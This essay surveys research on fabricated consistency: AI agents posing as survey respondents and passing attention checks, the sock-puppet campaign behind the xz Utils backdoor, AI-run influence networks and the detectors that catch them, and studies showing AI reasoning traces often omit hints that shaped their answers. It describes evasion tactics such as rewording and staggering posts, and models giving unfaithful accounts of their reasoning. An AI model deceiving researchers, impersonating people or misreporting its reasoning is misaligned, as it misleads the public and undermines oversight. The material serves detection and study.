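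Livingston cites an earlier case in which the supporting evidence came from different people. The defendant, Tin Yat Chin, offered signed credit-card receipts to support his alibi. Store managers explained how their shops produced the receipts, his wife testified that she had not made the purchases, and a handwriting expert said the signature was his. The appeals court held that this evidence was enough to let the jury see the receipts, despite some question about when the copies had been signed. His wife had an obvious reason to help him, but a forger would also have had to deceive or recruit the expert and the store managers.

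## Survey respondents invented by AI

Researchers who run online surveys seldom meet their respondents. They usually pay a company to supply them, often at a dollar or two each, and decide from the answers whom to keep. Much of that decision depends on whether a respondent's answers are consistent.

### How surveys screen respondents

Some respondents click through a questionnaire without reading it, and crude bots fill in forms at random to collect the payment. Researchers try to catch both with attention checks, which anyone who reads the question should pass. A check might tell the respondent to select "disagree", or ask what happened in a passage on the previous page. Researchers also use reversed items, which ask about the same attitude in opposite ways, so a person who agrees with "I enjoy hard problems" should disagree with "I avoid thinking when I can". They may ask for the same information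 twice, such as a year of birth at the start and an age at the end, and they look for answers that don't belong together, such as a 22-year-old with grandchildren.

A random clicker will fail many of these tests. On a five-point scale, random answers to a reversed pair come within one point of mirroring each other 52% of the time, but they do so on four pairs in a row only 7% of the time. If 90% of attentive people pass all four, an attentive person is about 12 times as likely to pass as a random clicker. A dishonest respondent could read every question and invent consistent answers, but that would take as long as answering honestly and pay the same. So researchers treated coherent answers as a sign that a person had paid attention. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* sums up two decades of practice as "Careful, coherent responding is good data", and argues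 that the rule is no longer reliable.

The rule has failed because, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out, the usual safeguards deal with inattention and misunderstanding, not with an adversary that adapts. An AI program that gives consistent answers to all four reversed pairs 99% of the time would lower the likelihood ratio from 12 to 0.9.

### A program with a persona and a memory

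Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested a program that completes surveys by itself. For each survey, the program draws a persona at random, in proportions based on the US census. Each persona has an age, sex, race, education level, income, party and home state. The program then gives an AI model (OpenAI's o4-mini in most of the tests) each question, along with the persona and all its earlier answers. The prompt, about 500 words long, contained general instructions to answer as that person would and no guidance on particular questions.

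Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, repeated each main experiment with 300 personas and evaluated 43,800 responses to 139 questions. On 20 attention checks, most of them from published research, the program made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. No persona claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president.

The answers were also consistent in places where no question checked for consistency. Average monthly rent rose from $591 for personas in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 for those in the highest, and personas who paid more rent reported more bathrooms. Personas aged 35 to 44 reported spending about four hours a week at their children's sporting events, while those over 65, who reported three children on average, spent none. The model's explanation for an 88-year-old grandmother's answer was that her children had grown up.

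In a real family, such answers agree because the children did grow up and stop playing. These personas had no children, and their answers agreed because the model had learned from its training text how such lives usually go and because the software kept supplying it with its earlier answers. MI5's B.1.a section needed indexed files and a staff of case officers to maintain the same consistency across some twenty channels to the Germans. Westwood's program completes a typical survey for about five cents, so if the survey pays $1.50, about 97% of that is profit.

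Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents who all favoured one candidate would have been enough to change who was leading. When Westwood told the program to favour one party, the personas still reported the same mix of party loyalties, but nearly all of them chose that party's candidate for 2028. This contradiction was obvious in a sample made up entirely of personas, but it would be hard to see if only a few dozen were mixed in with 1,600 real people.

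### Where the personas were less convincing

When asked for the capitals of all the American states, the personas got 74.8% right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for typical respondents. Their mistakes still followed a sensible pattern. Personas with postgraduate degrees got 95.5% right, while those who had not finished high school got 30%, and personas did better on their own state's capital than on the rest.

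Suresh (2025), in *Two-Faced Social Agents*, found a similar weakness in three other models. Each played 15 rich, middle-income or poor personas and answered 28 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got full marks as every persona. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly higher as poorer personas, the reverse of the pattern among real students. But all three models' answers varied with the persona's wealth when the questions concerned risk or spending. Models evidently stay in character more easily on matters of taste than on questions with a right answer. Difficult questions do not always expose a model, however, since Westwood's program declined 97.7% of the tasks that few humans could do.

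One psychological scale in Westwood's experiment had low reliability. The usual measure of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, shows how far the items on a scale rise and fall together from one respondent to the next. For k items with an average correlation of r, its standardised form is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 have an alpha of 0.81. On the Need for Chaos scale, which measures the wish to see society torn down, the personas' alpha was only 0.49. The model never endorsed two of the items, and nearly every persona scored close to the minimum. When respondents hardly differ, their answers have little shared variation, so alpha can be low even if each respondent answers consistently. Westwood attributes the lack of endorsements partly to the model's safety training, and says a small change to the prompt corrected it.

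A second scale, Need for Cognition, had the opposite problem. It measures how much people enjoy thinking, and its alpha was 0.99. For a ten-item scale, that requires an average correlation between items of about 0.91, so each item nearly repeats the others.

### Answers that fit together too well

AI personas might be detectable if they are more coherent than people. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares personas played by 28 models with real respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on 52 questions about attitudes. It measures what political scientists call constraint, which is how well a person's view on one subject predicts their views on others.

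Both measures start from the correlations between every pair of questions. The first is the largest share of the variation between respondents that a single scale, such as one running from left to right, can account for. That share would be about 2% if the 52 questions were unrelated, and 100% if one underlying position determined every answer. The second measure uses the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 if no answer helps to predict another and 0 if at least one answer follows exactly from the rest. For two questions the determinant is 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.91 and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.19. The determinant also reflects links between answers that have nothing to do with the main scale.

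The AI personas' attitudes were substantially more constrained than people's. Much of the difference came from the persona descriptions. When Barrie and Cerina controlled for demographic traits, constraint fell far more among the personas than among the humans, which suggests that the models generate opinions largely from the profile. Among people, many attitudes remain linked even when the demographics are the same. The personas also exaggerated the main dimension of opinion and lacked the lesser ones. A sample of such personas would probably contain too few respondents like a devout churchgoer who wants higher taxes on the rich.

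Overly predictable opinions are easier to detect in a group than in one respondent, because some real people also have perfectly predictable opinions. Suppose that 20% of people and 60% of AI personas take their party's side on all ten issues in a poll, and that 5% of respondents are AI. A respondent who takes their party's side every time has only a 14% chance of being AI. But about 20 in a group of 100 people would do this, compared with 60 in a group of 100 personas, and such a large difference is very unlikely to arise by chance. The difference is harder to detect when people and personas are mixed. In a poll of 1,000 with 5% AI, about 220 respondents would take their party's side on every issue, compared with an average of 200 in an all-human poll. An all-human poll would reach 220 by chance about one time in sixteen, and the researcher would need to know the human average to notice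 the excess at all.

A computer can find more in a single questionnaire than a reader can. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work that 263 employees had answered in 2020. A simple classifier, a program that learns to sort examples, could tell the models' questionnaires from the humans'. Its median score was 0.99, meaning that, given one AI questionnaire and one human one, it would correctly identify which was which 99% of the time. One difference was that the models used a narrower part of the answer scale. But nobody had told these models to avoid detection, and the researchers could compare their answers with hundreds of genuine answers to the same questions, which someone running a new survey would not have.

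Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also warn that over-coherent answers inflate reliability statistics. A researcher who discards inconsistent respondents may therefore remove careless people and keep the AI. The extra coherence can also produce effects that are absent from human answers. In the Lithuanian data, the team tested whether one attitude might influence another through a third. For seven of these chains, the human answers showed no effect, but the models' answers showed a statistically significant effect in four.

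Westwood found the same tendency when he ran his program through an experiment on whether people would rather attack a non-democracy than a democracy. The personas' support for a strike was 34 percentage points higher when the target was a non-democracy, compared with a difference of only about 9 points among people in an earlier study. The model could usually identify what the experiment was about. A researcher hoping to confirm that people have this preference would have little reason to question such a clear result.

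### Clues outside the answers

A respondent can pass a test without doing what the test was meant to require. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran agents, AI programs that can operate a web page on their own, through a test survey 600 times, using three small models that fit on one computer. Every run that reached the end passed the attention checks, including one that required choosing the right picture. The models could not process images, but they could read the labels and file names that web designers attach to them. When the team replaced these with meaningless ones, accuracy fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. A model that could process images lost less accuracy. Removing such labels would also make the survey harder for blind respondents, who rely on them.

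Another approach is to look for signs of AI in what respondents write. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) used three real surveys from before 2020, when the answers were certainly human. They had AI models imitate individual respondents and tested six existing detectors of AI-written text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best detectors scored between 0.79 and 0.93 when a model answered each question without a persona. When agents imitated a particular respondent throughout, the best detector in each test averaged only 0.61.

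The team did better, averaging 0.75, by examining each respondent's answers together. The agents were again detectable by their regularity, this time in how they answered rather than in what they said. They answered more of the optional questions and kept their answers to a more even length, while people skip optional questions, answer some in two words, and write at length about others. In a survey on mental health in the technology industry, the agents typically filled in ten text boxes where people filled in two.

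This is still a weak test for judging an individual. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of humans, it catches 27.7% of agents, compared with 12.0% for the best text detector. If 100 of 1,000 respondents are agents, it will flag about 28 agents and 45 people. It also needs several written answers from each respondent and a few answers known to be human.

Statistical clues can also mislead researchers. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* revisits its team's earlier suggestion, based on patterns in response times, that bots had entered one of their datasets. The team now accepts a critic's demonstration that such patterns were not enough to show that bots were present.

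Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) began the most thorough field test so far, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by giving a survey with 12 tests for AI to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents. Five of the tests worked, none of them attention checks. These five relied on differences in how programs and people handle a survey, such as how they type and whether they obey instructions that only a program would read. The in-person group revealed that some of the other tests were useless because many humans failed them.

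Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five tests, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one. The team then surveyed 893 respondents on seven platforms. The failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which is popular with academics, to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the in-person rate.

The tests caught six agents every time, all built by designers who had not seen the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. That agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Using it to earn survey payments would currently lose money, but someone who wanted to change a poll's result might be willing to pay $6 a respondent. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their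 tests so that designers can't prepare for them.

### Why some agents admit to being AI

The simplest test for AI respondents is to ask them to identify themselves. One question told humans to type 17 and AI models to type the first five digits of pi, and Westwood's program typed 17 every time.

Xu and Malkin (2026) got nearly the opposite result in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In February 2026 they asked three commercial agents that control a web browser, from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, to complete a survey about drones, 270 times in all. Google's Gemini agent refused every time, after reading in the consent form that the researchers wanted genuine human answers. Anthropic's Claude finished 35 surveys and Perplexity's agent finished 28. In 61 of those 63, the agent stated that an AI had been used.

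The two experiments differed mainly in what the models were told and in the software around them. Westwood gave the model a human persona and told it to answer as a human would. Xu and Malkin typed short requests such as "Fill out the survey for me" into consumer products, which come with their makers' instructions and limits. Those limits seem to affect whether a model completes a survey. In the basic version of the survey, Claude and Perplexity finished 18 of 20 attempts when the request only gave an opinion about new technology, but 5 of 20 when it asked them to avoid detection. The models and the wording of the question also differed, and neither experiment separates these causes. Zhang and colleagues told their commercial agents not to admit being AI, and a question about AI use was not among the five tests that worked.

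An admission is therefore good evidence of AI, but a denial is very weak evidence against it, even when the respondent is a person. Xu and Malkin ran their main study in mid-2025, before such agents were common. None of the 150 Prolific respondents admitted using AI, but in one group of 50, 8% had copied and pasted text in ways that suggested they had. A typical pattern was to copy a survey question and paste in a long answer from elsewhere. On Mechanical Turk, 83.7% of respondents either showed such a pattern or said they had used AI. Xu and Malkin could not confirm any individual case, and an honest person who drafts answers in another program might also be flagged.

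Their study also contains a small example of a pattern that is visible only across a group of responses. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, and six of those 16 named Alan Turing. Only one of the 153 other respondents named a scientist or technologist. A single respondent choosing Turing would not be suspicious, but six choosing him in a small survey is hard to explain by chance.

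### How many respondents are AI

Westwood acknowledges that an agent's ability to pass a survey does not show how many agents are taking surveys. He also notes that he did not compare the agent's answers with those of a large human sample and that, to save time, he generated most of them without entering them into a live survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that besides passing a questionnaire, a fake respondent must join a panel, build up a credible history, and avoid checks for coordinated accounts across many surveys. They distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate in a panel with no human involved. Only the last kind would have to do all this unaided, and Westwood did not test it. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to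 advise it.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study funded by Prolific, looked directly for AI agents among 5,200 respondents in 13 samples. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of the responses in 12 samples and about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. The tool had made no mistakes in a trial with 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by humans. Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the tool and that Prolific has a financial interest in the result.

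The flagged responses were less consistent than most human ones, while real AI agents that the team ran for comparison outscored humans on nearly every measure of quality. The researchers concluded that they had mostly caught old-fashioned scripted bots. Inconsistency evidently still helps identify those bots and careless people. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users did worse than others on a simple comprehension question, probably because they used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

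The three figures for Mechanical Turk, 84%, 41% and 16%, measure different things. Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have help with a written answer, Zhang and colleagues counted anyone who failed at least one of five tests, and Prolific's tool looks for automated programs. All three studies found large differences between platforms. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026.

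### Recruiting people from a list

Researchers can choose the respondents in advance instead of judging the answers afterward. In address-based sampling, they draw homes at random from a list and invite the people who live there. Suppose they draw 5,000 addresses from a list of 130 million, and a fabricator controls 100 of the addresses on the list. The chance of drawing at least one of those 100 is about 1 in 260. By contrast, the same fabricator could open 100 accounts on a platform that lets anyone join and wait for surveys. The address list is an external record because somebody else compiled it before the survey, for another purpose.

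Westwood recommends address-based samples, electoral registers, or carefully vetted panels for research that needs high assurance. *Public opinion trends in American society* likewise considers the threat much greater when an AI can volunteer than when researchers have identified participants beforehand. Face-to-face interviews, which the General Social Survey still uses, remove the threat almost entirely.

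A survey company can verify its panel members' identities without knowing whether they wrote their own answers. The polling company Verasight explains in *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) how it checks panel members against phone and voter records and compares their answers across surveys. Even so, nine of its 105 respondents failed at least one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a significantly higher rate than among people tested in person. These nine may have been real, registered voters who used a chatbot to answer the survey.

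Recruiting this way is slower and more expensive, and it can narrow the range of people a small team reaches. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific researcher who led the prevalence study, told Retraction Watch that going back to in-person interviews alone would be "extremely regressive", because such samples are usually less diverse. Checking identities also creates privacy problems, particularly in surveys about illness, crime or sex, where people may answer honestly only if they feel anonymous.

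Many people on a list will not reply, and those who do may be unusual. If people who trust strangers are half the population but reply twice as often as everyone else, they will make up two thirds of the sample. Researchers can correct for some differences by giving more weight to groups that replied less, but only where they know each group's true share of the population. They can get those shares from a census for age and sex, but not for trust in strangers.

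## Invented people who vouch for one another

Most online communities have no predetermined list of members. Anyone can join a software project or a political discussion under any name, so existing members judge newcomers by how consistently they behave and by what other members say about them. One person can fake both by posing as the newcomer and some of the other members.

### The volunteer who took over xz

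xz Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, and many Linux systems rely on its code. In 2021 its maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into the software, was an unpaid volunteer called Lasse Collin. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, reconstructs how an attacker gained control of the project.

A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch in October 2021. More patches followed, and they still seem fine. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the xz mailing list that Jia Tan's work was waiting too long, although Lasse Collin, the maintainer of xz, had already accepted four of the patches. Someone called Dennis Ens soon joined in. Collin explained that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens replied that "the community desires more" and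 suggested that he hand over part of it. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of the year, and published their first release in March 2023.

In February 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in files that were supposedly for testing the software. On affected systems, it let the attacker run any command without logging in, through SSH, the program administrators use to control a computer remotely. An account called Hans Jansen, which had contributed a change the backdoor relied on, then asked the Linux distribution Debian to adopt the latest version. Several other unfamiliar accounts supported the request, and Debian adopted that version two days later.

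By then Jia Tan had done more than two years of useful work and had the maintainer's public endorsement and apparent support from impatient users. The work was real, like most of what MI5's double agents told the Germans, but it was weak evidence of honesty, because someone planning to betray the project would do the same work to gain access. The complaints were even weaker evidence, because Kumar and Ens sounded like two people who had separately lost patience but were probably invented by the same attacker. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the e-mail addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. Collin could have searched for them in 2022, but honest people also open new addresses for mailing lists, and a volunteer has little reason to investigate users for being impatient.

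The main persona also had small flaws. One change carried a different e-mail address, and another gave the name as "Jia Cheong Tan". Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, quotes an account of an earlier change to another project, in which the same user replaced a function with a less secure one and nobody noticed at the time. Honest programmers also make mistakes like these, so spotting them would have proved little.

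The attack failed because a software engineer, Andres Freund, investigated a delay. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. At first he thought someone had tampered only with Debian's copy. Even after finding the backdoor, he considered whether someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed supposed fixes for the errors on several mailing lists.

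The login time was an external record, and the attacker apparently had not expected anyone to measure it. Fortunately, few distributions had released the affected versions for general use yet.

### Personas kept on file

Neither Cox nor Freund mentions AI, and the attacker needed more than two years to win control using a few invented people. AI makes it practical to run many more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) described a commercial influence service that used Claude to run more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X, each with its own political alignment. Claude wrote their replies in suitable languages and decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post.

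The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025) quotes Anthropic's fuller report on how the operators kept the personas stable. They stored each persona's attributes, past interactions and favourite themes as structured data (JSON) and kept them up to date. An account could then stay in character on both platforms, much as MI5's files kept its agents' stories consistent. The operators also told the accounts to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm. A real person might respond the same way, so a joking reply didn't show whether an account was genuine.

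The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but Anthropic found that none of their content went viral. That was partly by design, since the service aimed to promote moderate opinions over a long period. Neither the engagement nor the lack of viral content shows whether anyone changed their mind.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine more cases of political influence. In one of them, the company traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. A visitor to one site would therefore have seen what looked like a newsroom with named staff and readers.

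Anthropic noticed the network on 11 September 2025, when the network's sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes. The sites also shared hosting, and most of the commenting accounts were created in the same two months. Each site might have seemed plausible alone, but the similarity between them exposed the network. Most of the articles had attracted little visible response.

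The other cases show how much operators value apparent independence. A former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write stories, and several outlets then repeated them so that the stories seemed independently confirmed. In an operation that Anthropic links to United Arab Emirates officials, an internal report called the "independence" of about 300 fake accounts their "greatest strategic asset".

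Operators can also invent a history or copy a real person's. A platform aimed at Malaysian voters managed about 1,000 X accounts and made each appear real for a while before using it. People linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk to his contacts from a clone of his Telegram account. A contact who compared the new messages with years of old ones would have found that they matched.

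### The argument about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect such networks to become much more dangerous. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents also need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

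They start from the fact that people form opinions partly by noticing what others think. This can be sensible, because a crowd's combined judgement may be better than an expert's, but only if its members judge independently. A swarm's personas could join communities that normally disagree and all arrive at the same view. Members of those communities would see what looked like agreement across political lines and give it more weight than any single voice, although one operator would control all the personas.

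The swarm could also test many versions of a message, keep the ones that worked, and stay in a community for years. Schroeder and colleagues add that fabricated discussion may enter the training data of AI models. They cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of domains but has few human visitors. Someone who then asked an AI model to check a claim might get the same operator's story again, from what seemed to be another source.

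The main objection is that influence operations have so far reached few people. Research that Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, and it detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI can remove the limits of cost and speed that human operators faced. But most of the operations that AI companies have exposed since 2016 also had small audiences.

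The companies rate these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic put the network of fake news sites and the Malaysian platform in Category Two, meaning they used several platforms but did not spread to real communities. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* describes a Category One campaign against American data centres.

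OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and the popularity of the posting accounts seemed to matter more than the use of AI. A program can produce posts with little effort, but they still need readers. In Anthropic's cases, the widest real reach came through state broadcasters that already had an audience.

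This evidence is weaker than it looks, because AI companies often catch an operation while its operators are still building it, when a small audience is to be expected. They also see only how their own models are used. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some actors switch to open-source models when its safeguards got in their way. The most successful operations may not have been found.

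Audience size is also the wrong measure for some deceptions. The xz attacker needed to persuade only one tired maintainer, and a few accounts were enough. Schroeder and colleagues say their predictions depend on how platforms and governments respond. So far, the evidence for their account of what the technology can do is stronger than the evidence for their fears about public opinion.

Some operators use real people's names instead of inventing supporters. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed Israeli expert community that Russian users of ChatGPT promoted. Its website listed famous scholars and published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. At least three of the listed affiliates were current or former experts at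 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The think tank's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that none of them had heard of the institute. Real people can deny an endorsement when asked, whereas a persona such as Jigar Kumar would presumably have confirmed it.

### Looking for clusters of accounts

Platforms can't check every user individually, so they look for accounts that behave too much alike. Similarity between accounts counts against their authenticity, even though agreement between witnesses is normally a reason to believe them. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) identifies the underlying assumption that real users usually act with some individuality. A persona's consistency over time, though, still counts in its favour.

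An analyst first lists what each account did, such as which links it shared, which phrases it used and when it posted. The analyst then connects accounts that did the same things and gives each connection a strength. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) mentions several ways to measure that strength. One is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two accounts have in common divided by the total number of distinct items they used. If two accounts each share ten links and six are the same, they used 14 distinct links, so their similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43. A program then searches the network for clusters of strongly connected accounts.

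To judge a cluster, the analyst needs to know how much similarity to expect among strangers. Suppose that 10,000 accounts each share ten links in a week, picked at random from 1,000 in circulation. Two accounts will have 0.1 links in common on average, and the chance of six or more is about 1 in 31 billion. There are about 50 million pairs of accounts, so the chance of finding even one such pair is about 1 in 600. If 20 accounts have all shared the same six links, which makes 190 pairs, the analyst can rule out coincidence.

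That does not rule out every innocent explanation. Suppose 500 of the accounts belong to honest people who read the same newsletter, which recommends eight articles a week. Each reader shares six of them, chosen at random, along with four other links. Any two readers then have at least four links in common, and about 4% of pairs have six or more. So roughly 5,300 pairs of honest readers pass the same threshold as the 190 fake pairs. The newsletter is a common source, but its readers are real people who chose to share its articles.

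Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, show that detecting coordination depends heavily on what an analyst attributes to chance. They tested whether accounts in 26 known influence operations acted closer together in time than independent accounts would, using seven kinds of action, such as reposting a message or using a hashtag. Under their simplest model of chance, which ignored people's daily routines and bursts of interest in a popular post, detection should have been easy in 84% of the cases they examined. When the model allowed for those bursts, the figure fell to 36%, partly because the data included only a sample of ordinary accounts for comparison.

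An unusually dense cluster proved to be poor evidence of an operation, because the team's methods found one in almost every case. In six cases under the simplest model, theory predicted that nobody could detect the operation. The methods found a significantly dense cluster in all six, but none matched the operation better than a random selection of accounts would have.

The simpler models of chance nevertheless found the known operations best, and one of the team's methods did better than earlier ones. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that this reflects how the examples were chosen. The operators made little attempt to imitate ordinary people's timing, possibly because platforms mostly catch those who don't try.

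### When each account writes differently

An operator with an AI model can avoid much of this similarity by having each persona make the same point in different words and at a different time of day. Someone who controls 70 news sites could also have each persona link to a different version of the same story, so that no two accounts share a link. The survey personas in earlier experiments could be detected as a group because they were too alike, but nobody had told most of them to differ.

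*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested how well detectors detect fake channels. The researchers collected messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025, then added fake channels in groups of five, ten or twenty. An AI model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each fake channel as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed an invented story. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew which channels were fake, something a platform rarely knows.

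The table gives the detectors' scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector compares | Campaign it catches | Score | Change that defeats or weakens it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Copied posts | 1.00 | AI rewords each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Links | Posts with the same link | 1.00 | No link | No use |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
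| Meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vaguer post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator gives up almost nothing by making the first three changes. The fourth detector was harder to evade because it compares what posts mean. It even found campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. To weaken it, an operator had to post less often and make vaguer claims, which probably also makes a campaign less persuasive.

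Even with a score of 0.87, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would typically have found no more than one fake. In the hardest test, each fake channel restated the story in its own voice once a day. A detector set to catch eight of the ten fakes would also have flagged about 30 honest channels. It wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones, though there were only eight of those. Channels that relay the same news agencies or official statements resemble a campaign even if nobody is coordinating them.

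Antonakaki and Ioannidis also cite the earlier BotSim study, where detectors trained on older bots lost accuracy against a simulated network of AI-driven accounts. Their own campaigns were synthetic and their fake channels only two weeks old, so real operators with older accounts might be harder to catch. But real operators are often careless. The owners of the 70 news sites published near-copies within three minutes, even though they had an AI model that could have reworded and staggered the articles.

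In a second experiment, AI models also wrote the honest channels' posts, and all the detectors failed. The simulated honest channels were about 40 times as similar to one another in meaning as the real ones, because the same model wrote for all of them in response to the same news. A detector set to catch 80% of the fake channels would have flagged more than half of the honest ones. If many real people start using the same few AI models to write their posts, similarity between accounts will become weaker evidence of coordination, even against a careless operator.

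Some of the simulated honest channels also began repeating the campaign's stories after seeing them, and the detectors flagged many of these channels as part of the campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using other evidence, such as an account's history, to separate a campaign from the people it has persuaded. That would catch new accounts, but an operator who had run a persona for two years, as the xz attacker did, could supply a convincing history.

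## Reasoning traces and AI agents' accounts of their work

Many AI models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer a question. The trace often helps the model with hard problems. It also looks like an explanation, so people use it to decide whether to trust the answer. They usually check its internal consistency, meaning whether each step follows from the last and the steps lead to the conclusion. But they want to know whether the trace is faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the answer.

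A reasoning trace can be consistent without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. The model calculates each word from all the text so far, including parts of the question that the trace never mentions. It has also learned from human explanations what an argument for almost any answer might look like. If an irrelevant detail in the question tips it towards answer B, it can still write a smooth argument for B. The steps come before the answer, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) warns that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". If a model writes about as smoothly whether or not the steps affected its answer, a smooth trace is little evidence that they did, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

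### Hints that the trace leaves out

To catch an unfaithful trace, researchers need to know what influenced the answer, so they often plant the influence themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two earlier experiments of this type. In one, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased the questions they gave models, for example by suggesting an answer that supposedly came from an expert. The suggestions systematically changed the answers, but the explanations did not mention them.

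In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues measured how often reasoning traces mention hints that influenced the model's answer. They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, its traces still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

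At rates like these, a trace that mentions no hint is weak evidence that no hint mattered. Suppose a hint decides the answer in half of all cases, and traces never mention a hint that had no effect. If a model's traces mention deciding hints 25% of the time, there is a 43% chance that a hint decided the answer when the trace mentions none. If they mentioned deciding hints 90% of the time, the chance would be 9%. An admission is much more informative than silence, as it was with the agents that filled in surveys.

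Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights, most of them newer than the ones Chen tested. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model's answer changed to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Young then used another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the trace in each of these cases acknowledged relying on the hint. In total, 69.7% did, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

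Young also classified the same traces with a second method. A program searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other AI models voted on the traces with no match. The table omits the sixth hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and vote |
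|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
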